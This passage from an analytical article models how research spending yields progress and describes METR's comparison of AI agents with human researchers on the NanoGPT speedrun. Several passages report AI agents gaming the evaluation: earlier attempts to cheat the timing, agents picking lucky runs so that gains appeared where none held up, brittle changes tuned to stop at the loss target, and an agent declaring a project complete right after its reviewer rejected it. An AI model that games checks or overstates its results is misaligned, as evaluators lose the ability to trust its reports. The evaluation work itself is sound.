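| US economy | 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
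| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The last four rows are much less reliable than the second because each rests on a single figure for average progress over the whole period, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision. One figure isn't enough to determine the several unknowns in the equation, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. They began with a range of plausible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the figure to narrow it. The table shows 90% intervals, which are valid only if the equation and the count of authors are right, and those assumptions can't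 be checked with a single figure.

The highest estimate, for logic solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true), has an especially thin basis. Erdil and colleagues started from an earlier study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to the solvers' progress as better hardware. Since hardware performance is usually said to double every two years, they assumed that the algorithms had also doubled in efficiency every two years.

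The estimate for the US economy uses plenty of data, but when Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which research effort has no effect, their model did not fit significantly better (p = 0.13). The claim that more researchers raised US productivity therefore needs other evidence. The same test for Stockfish gave p = 0.004.

### A worked example with two endpoints

Suppose that total effort on a program rises fivefold, from 1 unit to 5, and that the program becomes 2.3 times as fast. Fitting a power law takes one line:

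r = ln 2.3 / ln 5 = 0.83 / 1.61 ≈ 0.5

A constant percentage return fits the two endpoints just as well as quickly diminishing returns do. If each of the four extra units of effort makes the program 23% faster, the total is 1.23⁴, which is also 2.3. Returns don't diminish on that curve, so β is 0 and r is infinite. A curve with a ceiling, set here at 2.5 times the original speed, fits too. The table compares all three.

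| Total effort | Constant percentage return | Power law | Ceiling at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

We can distinguish the curves only by their shape between the endpoints. At the halfway point, 3 units of effort, the power law predicts a speed 16% higher than the constant percentage return does, a gap that an accurate stopwatch can easily detect. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts. If effort doubles again, from 5 units to 10, one curve predicts that speed will nearly triple and another that it will hardly change.

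Effort is much harder to measure than speed. Suppose the true curve is the one with a constant percentage return. The program reaches a speed of 1.77 after about 3.7 units of work, but only 3 have been recorded by then. The recorded point lies exactly on the power law, so an error of a fifth in the hours up to the middle of the project is enough to make one curve look like the other. Human work on the NanoGPT speedrun has almost the same endpoints as this example, and METR interprets the shape between them as a β of about zero.

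### What goes wrong

Unrecorded failures are probably the most common problem. A public list of records contains the ideas that worked, but two prolific speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't. If failures take up a constant share of the work, leaving them out makes each gain appear to take less work than it did, but doesn't change r, because every total is too low by the same factor. If that share grows as the easy ideas run out, the estimate of r is too high. In the example, if the final total was actually 10 units because more than half of the later work went into unrecorded attempts, r is 0.36 instead of 0.5.

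Counting borrowed ideas moves the estimate of r the other way. Contributors to a project often adapt methods that other people spent years developing. If 5 units of earlier research elsewhere made the project possible, total effort rose only from 6 to 10 units, and the same 2.3-fold gain implies an r of 1.6. A forecast for a single project may be able to leave out that earlier research if the supply of outside ideas will continue, but an estimate of what would happen if agents did all the research has to include it, because the agents would have to supply those ideas themselves.

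Computing power is a further complication because AI researchers need it for experiments and have gained much more of it as their numbers have grown. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. An OpenAI study they used found that the computing needed to run image recognition at a fixed standard fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which would put r above 1, though whether that implies runaway progress is a separate question.

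This kind of estimate attributes to researchers all the gains that their extra computing made possible. Suppose that labor and computing matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product. If both rise fivefold, effort also rises fivefold, and with an r of 0.5 the program becomes 2.3 times as fast. If labor alone rises fivefold, effort rises 2.2-fold and the program becomes 1.5 times as fast. Agents could bring about the second situation by multiplying labor without adding chips. Because labor and computing grew together in the past, we can't tell from past data how much each contributed. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed supply of computing would slow progress, but they argue that more efficient algorithms would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

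Effort can also follow progress instead of causing it. If people join a project because it has started to go well, effort and progress will rise together even if the newcomers contribute little. The usual remedy is to find a factor that changes effort and affects progress only through effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for Stockfish and didn't find a convincing one.

Finally, there are usually too few data points. Even without noise, the Jones equation needs at least four dated measurements of A to determine θ, γ and β. When effort and technology have both grown steadily, a long record may hold little more information than four measurements. The US data cover 67 years, but the two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that they separate γ from β only about as well as three independent observations would. The ratio r is easier to estimate, because many different pairs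 of γ and β imply nearly the same ratio.

This may help explain why published estimates of the separate exponents differ so much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier analyses, many based on patents, in which γ ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. The exponent on existing knowledge, which corresponds to 1 − β, ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. Any value above 1 makes β negative, which would mean that ideas are getting easier to find.

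A ceiling is even harder to establish from a short record. One fitted to the small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun would probably have proved too low after Brunborg's table of hints, and one fitted to Stockfish's early record would probably have proved too low in 2020. A flattening curve shows that the current approach is running out of improvements, but a new approach can still raise the ceiling.

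### What a single number leaves out

Cunningham and Shetty point out that most models of research describe the state of technology with one number, A. These models account only for how far A has risen, so they don't distinguish between shallow and deep contributions. Even with perfect data, that makes it hard to tell whether agents find only easy improvements.

Two versions of a training program might both take 100 seconds. Agents have tuned every setting of the first version but added no new ideas. The second has a powerful new optimizer, installed yesterday with rough settings. A is the same for both, so the Jones equation predicts the same progress from the same effort. But an agent would probably find a lot to improve in the second version and very little in the first.

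The equation also combines all research into a single quantity, R. Including agents therefore requires a fixed rate for converting hours of agent work into hours of human work. If agents can make only some of the improvements, no fixed rate will be right. An agent might make as much progress as ten people in its first week and none in its tenth, while the people working beside it progress at their usual pace.

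For the same reason, a positive β has two possible explanations, with different implications for agents. One is that every remaining improvement has become harder to find. Agents and people would then slow down together, and agents could keep their advantage by being cheaper. The other is that the easy improvements have gone while the hard ones are no harder than before, in which case agents would stall while people kept finding improvements. Both explanations can produce the same curve of A against total effort, so distinguishing them requires a model that counts the improvements agents can find separately from those they can't.

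## A model in which agents can find only some of the improvements

In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty proposed a model that separates the two kinds of improvement. They compare research to picking apples. A person can reach every apple on the tree, while a robot costs less to run but reaches only the low ones. An apple counts as low if the robot can reach it, no matter how hard it is for people to find.

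### The equation

In the model, each small amount of spending finds a fixed fraction of the remaining improvements. If people work alone, searching at rate r_H and spending x_H, the share of improvements left is e^(−r_H x_H).

Agents search in the same way at rate r_A, but only among the share λ of improvements within their reach. People are searching that group too, so what remains of it is λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A). Only people can find the rest, which leaves (1−λ)e^(−r_H x_H). Adding the two groups gives the model's main equation:

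remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Both terms contain e^(−r_H x_H), so the equation also splits into two factors:

remaining = e^(−r_H x_H) × [1 − λ + λe^(−r_A x_A)]

The left factor depends only on spending on people, and the right one only on spending on agents. The right factor can't fall below 1 − λ, however much is spent on agents. Most of the model's predictions follow from this.

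In the fuller version, λ is the robot's height, and the share of apples below that height varies from tree to tree. The same agent can therefore find a large share of the improvements in one field and a small share in another. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents can find relatively few of the improvements in pretraining, because checking whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and harnesses, where trials are cheap.

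### A worked example

Suppose agents can find 30% of the improvements (λ = 0.3) and search ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_H = 1, r_A = 10). Suppose also that one unit of spending is $100,000, enough for people alone to find 63% of the improvements.

At the start, money spent on agents brings in improvements at a rate of λr_A = 3, compared with r_H = 1 for people, so agents should go first. Their return falls as they use up what they can find. Spending should switch to people when the two returns are equal:

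λr_A e^(−r_A x_A) = r_H [1 − λ + λe^(−r_A x_A)]

Solving for x_A gives the switching point:

x_A = (1/r_A) ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1−λ) r_H)] = 0.1 × ln(2.7/0.7) ≈ 0.135

That is $13,500. About 78% of the improvements remain at that point, and all further money should go to people. The formula doesn't contain x_H, so the right amount to spend on the agent doesn't depend on how long people have already worked on the problem.

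| Total budget | Left if agents do all the work | Left if people do all the work | Left with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| $13,500 | 78% | 87% | 78% |
| $34,000 | 71% | 71% | 63% |
| $50,000 | 70% | 61% | 54% |
| $100,000 | 70% | 37% | 33% |
| $200,000 | 70% | 14% | 12% |

The agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with it, is about $34,000. If the sponsor then spends another $34,000, a second agent run gains less than 1 percentage point, while people gain about 21, whether they take over from the agent or from other people. An agent may therefore match one researcher on a small budget, even though two agents would gain less than two researchers.

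In this example, people alone would have needed about $25,100 to get down to 78%, so the agent saved about $11,600. It never saves more than that. At any larger budget, the best mix achieves what people alone would have achieved with an extra $11,600. Even an agent that cost nothing would save only $35,700, because that is what it would cost for people to find the same 30%.

### What the model predicts

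The model's most direct prediction is that an agent leads early, then levels off and falls behind. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that both experts and agents have attempted. More recent evidence is less favorable to the model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI research problems. Each contestant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The limit was 40 hours of computing on one H100 and five days overall. On average, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

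On average, then, the experts had not overtaken Opus 5.5 when their budget ran out. In the apple-picking model, this means Opus 5.5's reach was at least as large as the share of improvements the experts found. That share could still be small, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems on which the best possible score is far beyond what an expert achieves. The experts might have overtaken Opus 5.5 in a longer contest, but the results are inconsistent with a reach so short that experts would pull ahead within days.

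The model also predicts that how much an agent can find depends on where it starts. If people have already found half of the improvements, the agent can find at most 30% of the rest. That is 15% of the original total instead of 30%, but the final program is much better, with 35% of the improvements left instead of 70%. Researchers could check this by starting the same agent from NanoGPT records set on different dates, as long as its language model wasn't trained on the later records.

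Earlier work by agents has a different effect. After the first $13,500 in the example, the agent can find only a tenth of the remaining improvements. It finds those ten times as fast as people do, so its return equals theirs at that point and then falls below it. A test that started from this code would give the same agent an expenditure horizon of zero. An agent may therefore score low on a heavily optimized program only because a similar agent has already made the improvements it could find.

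When a stronger model arrives, progress should jump once and then return to its old pace. If reach rises from 30% to 40%, the new agents cut the remaining share from 70% to 60% and stall again. Cunningham and Shetty expect the total to look smooth anyway, because companies release models often and keep updating harnesses. This makes public records a weak test. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running optimization problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun and Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration in any of them by August 2026. Only two of the records included contributions from language models. In one of these, a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system cut the best time by about 23%, which was not an outstanding gain for that contest. Small jumps like this are consistent with a short reach, but they would also occur if few people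 had spent much money on running agents.

Security flaws may provide a better test. The same METR survey counted 36 disclosed vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, by late June 2026, up from 9 in all of 2025. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August. If the model is right, discoveries should slow once agents have found most of the flaws they can find, then speed up again when stronger agents arrive. If the same agent kept finding flaws in unchanged code at a steady rate, that would be evidence against the model.

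Finally, the model predicts that agents leave people's percentage returns unchanged. In the factored equation, each dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of what remains, whatever the agents have done. On a logarithmic plot, the line for people drops when agents are added but keeps its slope. This holds only because the model assumes that people find both groups of improvements equally easily, which seems doubtful. If people instead found improvements within the agents' reach three times as fast as the others, their rate would fall from 1 to about 0.63 once agents had found all of those, and research would seem to have become harder.

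### The link to the Jones equation

The share of improvements found can't exceed 100%, but the technology A in the Jones equation can grow without limit. Cunningham and Shetty connect the two by defining A as

A = [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β)

With people alone, ln(1/remaining) is just r_H x_H. A is then (r_H x_H)^(1/β), the usual power law with γ equal to 1. Adding agents gives

A = [r_H x_H + ln(1/(1 − λ + λe^(−r_A x_A)))]^(1/β)

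Agents' work is therefore equivalent to extra human effort, up to a cap. In the example, the first dollar spent on agents is worth three spent on people, and each further dollar is worth less, until the total reaches the cap of $35,700. The ordinary Jones equation would instead need a fixed exchange rate between agent hours and human hours.

How much the agent appears to add depends on how much work people have already done. When β = 1 and people have spent $100,000 on a program, an agent that costs nothing and has a reach of 30% raises A by 36%. If they have spent $1 million, the same agent raises A by less than 4%, although in both cases it finds 30% of what remains. An agent that seems to add almost nothing to a mature program might therefore add a lot to a new one.

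The formula doesn't cover a β of 0, which is METR's rough estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun. If β is 0, the same agent would raise A by the same percentage at any stage, so a small gain on a mature program would be evidence of short reach, which it isn't when β is 1.

### Estimating reach and rate from a cost curve

To estimate an agent's reach and rate, one would start several copies from the same code, re-validate their improvements and plot the average gain against total cost, including experiments. The model implies a curve of the form

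gain = G(1 − e^(−r_A x))

where G is the gain at the ceiling. A fit gives both G and r_A, and the agent gets halfway to its ceiling after spending 0.69/r_A.

To get λ from G, we would have to divide G by the total gain available, which nobody knows. But we can estimate what it would cost people to achieve the same gain. If an agent levels off at a 3% speed-up and each 1% costs $2,000 in human labor, the same speed-up would cost about $6,000 in human labor. For someone deciding whether to pay for agents or researchers, that figure is more useful than λ.

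The run has to be long enough for the agent to slow down. While spending is small, the gain is approximately λr_A x, so the data reveal only the product of reach and rate. An agent with λ = 0.3 and r_A = 10 starts almost exactly like one with λ = 0.6 and r_A = 5:

| Spent on the agent | Gain with λ = 0.3, r_A = 10 | Gain with λ = 0.6, r_A = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5.4 points | 5.7 points |
| $20,000 | 26 points | 38 points |
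| $100,000 | 30 points | 60 points |

After $2,000 of spending, ordinary noise between runs would probably hide the difference between the two agents. After $100,000, one agent has found twice as much as the other. An agent that makes little progress in a short test could be searching quickly with few improvements it can find, or searching slowly with many left to find.

A flat curve doesn't prove that an agent has reached its ceiling either, because agents often stop trying. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long projects that both used less than half of their budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one of the projects, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then never revised its approach, although 110 hours remained.

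Long sessions can also make agents worse. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts did but fell behind as their sessions grew, so several short sessions could beat one long one. *Infrathon* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six programming tasks from AI infrastructure, comparing one long run per task with the best of two or four short runs that used the same total GPU time. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, and the three it lost were all in Claude's runs.

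In the apple-picking model, the best of several short runs can't beat a long run, because each short run covers only part of the same ground. When Claude's long runs lose to the best of several short ones, the cause is therefore either luck in picking the best of several attempts or some harm from long sessions. Looking only at the long runs could underestimate which improvements Claude can find. One remedy is to restart the agent from its best code, with an empty memory, each time it stops improving. If progress resumes, the agent had not yet reached its limit.

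Cunningham and Shetty did not fit their model to a cost curve. They give two estimates of what agents were worth in March 2026, a week and a month of professional work. If a year of human work would find 63% of the improvements to a program, these estimates imply a λ of about 2% and about 8%. The week comes from Greenblatt's single task, and the month from what they call "a very loose reading of the evidence". Greenblatt's figure may not measure reach, because better prompting could easily fix some of the agent's wasteful use of resources, as Greenblatt says in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

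### Where the assumptions may fail

The model's most important assumption is that agents can never find 70% of the improvements. Suppose they can find these, but at a rate of 0.1 instead of zero. After $100,000, an agent working alone would leave 63% of all improvements unfound instead of 70%, while people would leave only 37%. If the price of running agents then fell tenfold, their rate on the difficult improvements would rise to 1, the same as people's, and people would never overtake them. In the original model, agents could still find at most 30% of the improvements after the same price cut. The three sweeps of the Erdős problems that Tao described suggest a fairly sharp limit in that case, at least at the budgets people tried.

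The model also assumes that finding one improvement doesn't affect the others. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) describes research more generally, as a search across a hidden landscape. AI could help a great deal if the landscape has a pattern, but it gives no advantage if every point is an independent random draw, because then testing is the only way to learn anything. The apple-picking model is a special case in which the landscape divides into separate parts, one for each improvement.

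Karpathy's 20 or so changes to nanochat fit that case well, since their gains added up. But a new optimizer, for example, usually needs a different learning rate, so a good one can look bad when tested with the old settings. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents are good at improving a design through small changes and worse at finding better designs that are very different. If so, an agent's ceiling depends partly on the design it started with. Starting ten agents from ten different designs would then raise the ceiling, whereas in the apple-picking model ten copies share one ceiling.

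Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model leaves out how human discoveries make room for new ones by agents. The speedrun offers good evidence of this effect, since refinements followed Muon and Prime Intellect found that agents needed new human records to keep improving. Suppose each improvement that only people can find opens up one of equal size that agents can find. Agents would then match people's progress for as long as people kept going, instead of stopping after a single jump. The agents' rate of progress would still depend on people, but their total contribution would have no cap.

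The model covers only agents that work alone, but agents that help people work faster could matter even more. If assistance makes researchers 20% more productive, then after about $180,000 of human work, that assistance has contributed more than the free agent with a reach of 30% ever could. It would also make the human line steeper, contrary to the prediction that people's percentage returns stay the same.

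The model leaves out the cost of experiments, and including it has the opposite effect, weakening the case for agents. Suppose that trying an idea takes $900 of a person's time and $100 of computing, while an agent's own running costs are negligible. The agent can then try ideas at a tenth of the price. If the computing costs $900 instead, trying an idea costs $900 with the agent and $1,800 with the person, so the agent tries only twice as many ideas per dollar. An agent with a reach of 30% has to be more than 3.3 times as fast per dollar to be worth using at all, so the higher computing cost rules it out even though its ability hasn't changed.

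It is unclear how far extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

The model also assumes that people would eventually find every improvement, so agents' only advantage is their lower price. If agents can find some improvements that people would never look for, then there is also a limit to what people can find, and a large enough budget should always be split between agents and people.

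## Comparing agents with human researchers at equal cost

The apple-picking model predicts that an agent will lead on a small budget and fall behind on a large one. In July 2026, Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues at METR measured the budget at which people overtake agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, using six AI models. The best AI model kept up with people until each side had spent about $3,300, roughly the cost of three days of a junior researcher's time.

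RE-Bench, METR's 2024 benchmark, had already found such a crossing. Agents scored higher than human experts when both had 2 hours for a task, but lower when both had longer. RE-Bench also plotted scores against money, but it left out the cost of computing for experiments and didn't rate agents by the point where the agent and human curves met. METR now uses that point as a measure, called the expenditure horizon.

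### How the measurement works

Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the score people reach for the same money. In a separate note on measures of ability, METR (2026) defines the horizon as the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people:

horizon = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

Finding it takes five steps:

1. Choose a problem with a numerical score and a starting point, such as the code as it stood on a given date.
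2. Estimate what people would have to spend from there for each further 1% of improvement. This gives the human line.
3. Run the agent from the same starting point on a large budget, and record its score against everything spent so far, including experiments.
4. Rerun the agent's intermediate versions many times, and replace the scores it claimed with the averages.
5. Find the budget at which the agent's curve meets the human line.

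Suppose human researchers spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement. An agent gains 1% for its first $1,000, reaches 1.4% after spending $3,500 in total, and then finds nothing more. Human researchers would also reach 1.4% for $3,500, so the agent's horizon is $3,500.

METR measures cost in dollars because an AI company has to decide whether to spend money on agents or on researchers. A full curve is also more informative than a pass mark. Many benchmarks record only whether an agent beat what a person did in 8 or 40 hours, so an agent that just misses gets the same result as one that found nothing.

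The horizon has no finite value if the agent leads at every budget. If the two lines are almost parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. One long run can't fully replace separate runs at each budget, because an agent told it has five days may start differently from one told it has an hour.

### Choosing the problem

METR lists eight conditions for a suitable problem and starting point:

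- The work resembles research at leading AI companies.
- The score is well defined.
- Past progress came in regular steps, with few sudden breakthroughs.
- There is some record of how much effort people put in.
- Checking an improvement is cheap.
- The starting code contains little earlier work by agents.
- The agent doesn't know what people did after the starting point.
- The agent's developer hasn't trained it on this problem.

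METR thinks the speedrun meets most of them. It produced Muon, which is now used to train large models. A training run takes less than two minutes, but results are noisy, so many runs have to be averaged.

Some of the conditions conflict. A recent starting point probably contains agents' work, but with an old one, the agent may have read about everything that followed. Requiring a clear score and cheap checks also favors the kind of task on which Greenblatt expects agents to do best. METR acknowledges that this could make agents look more useful for AI research than they are.

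### What a 1% improvement costs people

Nobody recorded how long people worked on the speedrun, so METR had to estimate the human effort. It interviewed two contributors who had together set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026, and asked them how long six of those records had taken.

| Record | Main change | Time saved | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Passing part of each token's representation to the next position | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
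| 38 | A routine for Muon, taken from a paper | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | A new rule for shrinking parameters during training | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | A schedule for the amount of text per training step | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | A reworked older idea | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | Paired Head Attention | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | | 9.8% | 142 | 14.5 |

Both contributors spent most of these hours on ideas that failed. The contributor of record 34 spent about 20 of the 25 hours looking for a promising hypothesis. The inventor of Paired Head Attention tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only Paired Head Attention worked.

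To estimate the labor behind the whole contest, METR used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. It read the code changes, discussion and timing logs for each record and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed, including dead ends. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% improvement. On the six records in the table, the judge's total was 37% too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. This gives about 1,650 hours for the whole contest up to April 2026, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour, which corresponds to a salary of $300,000 a year.

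The correction depends on only six records, and the judge often disagreed with the contributors on these. The judge estimated about 7 hours for record 46, which had taken 40, because the code showed little of the reading and experiments behind it. METR's 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the total could be from about 1,100 to 2,700 hours.

Up to about record 19, in January 2025, people spent roughly $50,000, and each 1% reduction in training time cost only about $200. Most of those records adopted known techniques that other people had paid to develop. METR therefore bases its human line on the later records, when contributors relied more on their own ideas. About $200,000 of work in that period cut the training time by 57%.

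Dividing $200,000 by 57 gives $3,500 per percentage point, well above METR's figure of $2,500. The reason is that each record saves a percentage of the time left by the record before it, so the gains multiply. Logarithms turn them into a sum:

ln(1/0.43) = 0.84

This is 84 log points, each a saving of about 1% of the current time. Each point therefore costs $200,000 / 84, or about $2,400, which is 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. METR rounds this to $2,500.

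The costs that METR left out would mostly raise this price. One of the two contributors had spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the speedrun, without assigning the time to any record. Divided among that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the table. METR also left out the time of people who tried and never set a record, although it is somewhat reassured that ten of the 38 contributors achieved 90% of the total speed-up. The two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs, which adds less than a tenth to the cost of their labor.

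METR also used the judge to compare original ideas with borrowed ones, and found that original ideas took about eight times as many hours per 1%. The method partly produces this result, because METR told the judge that a technique labeled as invented had probably needed a lot of exploration. The interviews suggest the opposite, although they cover only a few cases. The invention Paired Head Attention took 9 hours per 1%, while the routine copied from a paper took 53.

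### Has the speedrun become harder?

METR expected each 1% speedup to cost people more as the code improved, but found that it cost about the same when the code ran in 3 minutes as when it ran in 1.5 minutes. In the Jones equation with γ equal to 1, the cost of a 1% gain is proportional to A^β, so it rises by a factor of 2^β when speed doubles. If the cost stays about the same, β is about zero.

The totals alone can't establish this. Cumulative spending rose fivefold and speed rose 2.3-fold, as in the earlier worked example, so a power law with β of about 2 fits the endpoints just as well. On that curve, the cost of a 1% gain would have risen from about $950 to about $4,800.

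METR's evidence against such a rise comes from the individual records. The average gain per record stayed flat, and the judge's estimates of hours barely correlated with the order of the records (R² = 0.01). The judge's instructions said that later code was more complex and took longer to change, which if anything pushed it toward finding a rise.

The interviewees also thought their costs had been stable, but they said this was because their tools and intuition were getting better while the remaining ideas were getting harder to find. If the two effects canceled out, β would be above zero for anyone whose skill stays the same, which could include an agent that begins each session with an empty memory.

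A moderate rise in cost could also have gone undetected. If β were 1, a 1% gain would have cost about $1,500 at the start of the period and $3,500 at the end. The judge has no record of failed attempts that contributors never mentioned, so it would miss much of an increase caused by more frequent failures. The six records from the interviews all come from the middle of the period, and their costs vary too much to show a trend.

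METR doubted that the stability would hold over a wider range, and later results support that doubt. Brunborg's table of hints brought a gain of 178 log points in October 2026, more than all the progress since the start of 2025. At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%, that gain would have cost about $445,000 of labor, far more than METR's estimate for the entire contest up to April. The rate describes a long series of small gains and can't be used to estimate the cost of a breakthrough. An agent could match people at that rate and still have no chance of finding Brunborg's method.

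### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR started its agents from record 78, the March 2026 code, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100 GPUs. METR's harness let the agents run experiments in parallel and prompted them to keep going, since agents often stop early. METR told them to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight.

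Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR protected the test. An agent could edit only one file. A separate program timed the run, checked that the model was untrained at the start, and calculated the loss itself from the model's raw predictions.

METR then re-validated the results by rerunning every version reported as an improvement, along with the three best versions from each $500 of spending, more than 40 times each. This confirmed no improvements from GPT-5 or Opus 4.1, whose final code was no faster than the code they had started with. Their scores had appeared to improve because they had selected lucky runs.

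| Model | Gain after re-validation | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |

The other two models also had positive horizons, the lower of them $600.

A gain of 1.5% would have taken a person about 24 hours at METR's rate. That agrees with Greenblatt's tentative estimate of a few days to slightly more than a week for a different task. Spending the full $10,000 on people would have produced a gain of about 4%.

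Opus 4.8's progress slowed sharply during its run. It met the human line at $3,300, after gaining about 1.3%. The remaining $6,700 or so added only about 0.2 points, at a cost of more than $30,000 per 1%. The apple-picking model predicts this slowdown, but it doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 had reached its ceiling. METR found that the newer models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars, a pattern in which progress keeps slowing but doesn't stop.

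METR's error bands cover only the noise in the scores, not how much the results would vary if the same model started again and tried different ideas. METR ran each model only once, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. The gap between those two and the models that found nothing is more convincing.

### Which changes the maintainer would accept

A change can pass re-validation and still be of little use to anyone else, so METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the main changes by the two best agents. The gains in the table are estimates from the agents' runs, so they add up to more than the re-validated totals.

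| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer training steps, with a larger share in the last stage, where the model reads longer stretches of text | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Opus 4.8 | A shorter attention range for some layers in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule and stopping when the loss touches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
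| Opus 4.8 | A longer attention range in those extra steps | 0.1% | Accept, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | A fix for occasional memory crashes | 0% | Reject, no impact |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's parameters over recent steps for the final test | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | No longer updating large parts of the network once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
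| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training data | 0.4% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | No longer updating some small parameters in the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Accept, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | More steps at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Accept, less general |

The maintainer would accept seven of the ten. METR estimates that a lower share of the speed-up is acceptable, about 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5, which leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. These gains are fairer to compare with human results, because the human line counts only records that the maintainer accepted. At $2,500 per 1% gain, the horizons are at most about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

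The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's faster data loading, which they called "the coolest one". The agent found it by measuring how long each training step took, and human contributors often make this kind of improvement. The maintainer described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would help the speedrun but be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, largely new combinations of the same few settings. METR says that people more often change the architecture or the underlying system, but adds that large savings had become harder for anyone to find over the previous year.

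The brittle changes come close to cheating. Loss fluctuates from step to step, so an agent that stops training the moment the loss first reaches 3.28 shortens its training time without making the model learn any faster. The maintainer thought that some of the underlying techniques, such as freezing parameters late in training, were reasonable, but that the agents had tuned them too closely to this one target.

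### How the price of human work changes the horizon

METR recalculated the horizons for two other prices of a 1% gain.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the price of human work raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold because the agent's gain where the lines cross also rises. Dividing each horizon by the price in its row shows that this gain is 0.12%, 1.32% and 1.44%. When human work is expensive, the lines cross after the agent has found nearly all the gains it will find, so the horizon is that total gain multiplied by the price. The $14,400 horizon is above the intended budget of $10,000, so METR must have either let the run continue or assumed that the agent's last score held.

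When human work is cheap, the lines cross almost at once. At every budget above $120, Opus 4.8's improvements cost more than $1,000 per 1% on average, so it was never more than 2.5 times as cost-effective as people who charge $2,500 per 1%. The agent in the previous section's worked example had a short reach but searched ten times as fast as people for the same money. On this evidence, Opus 4.8 also ran out of improvements early, but its cost advantage before then was much smaller.

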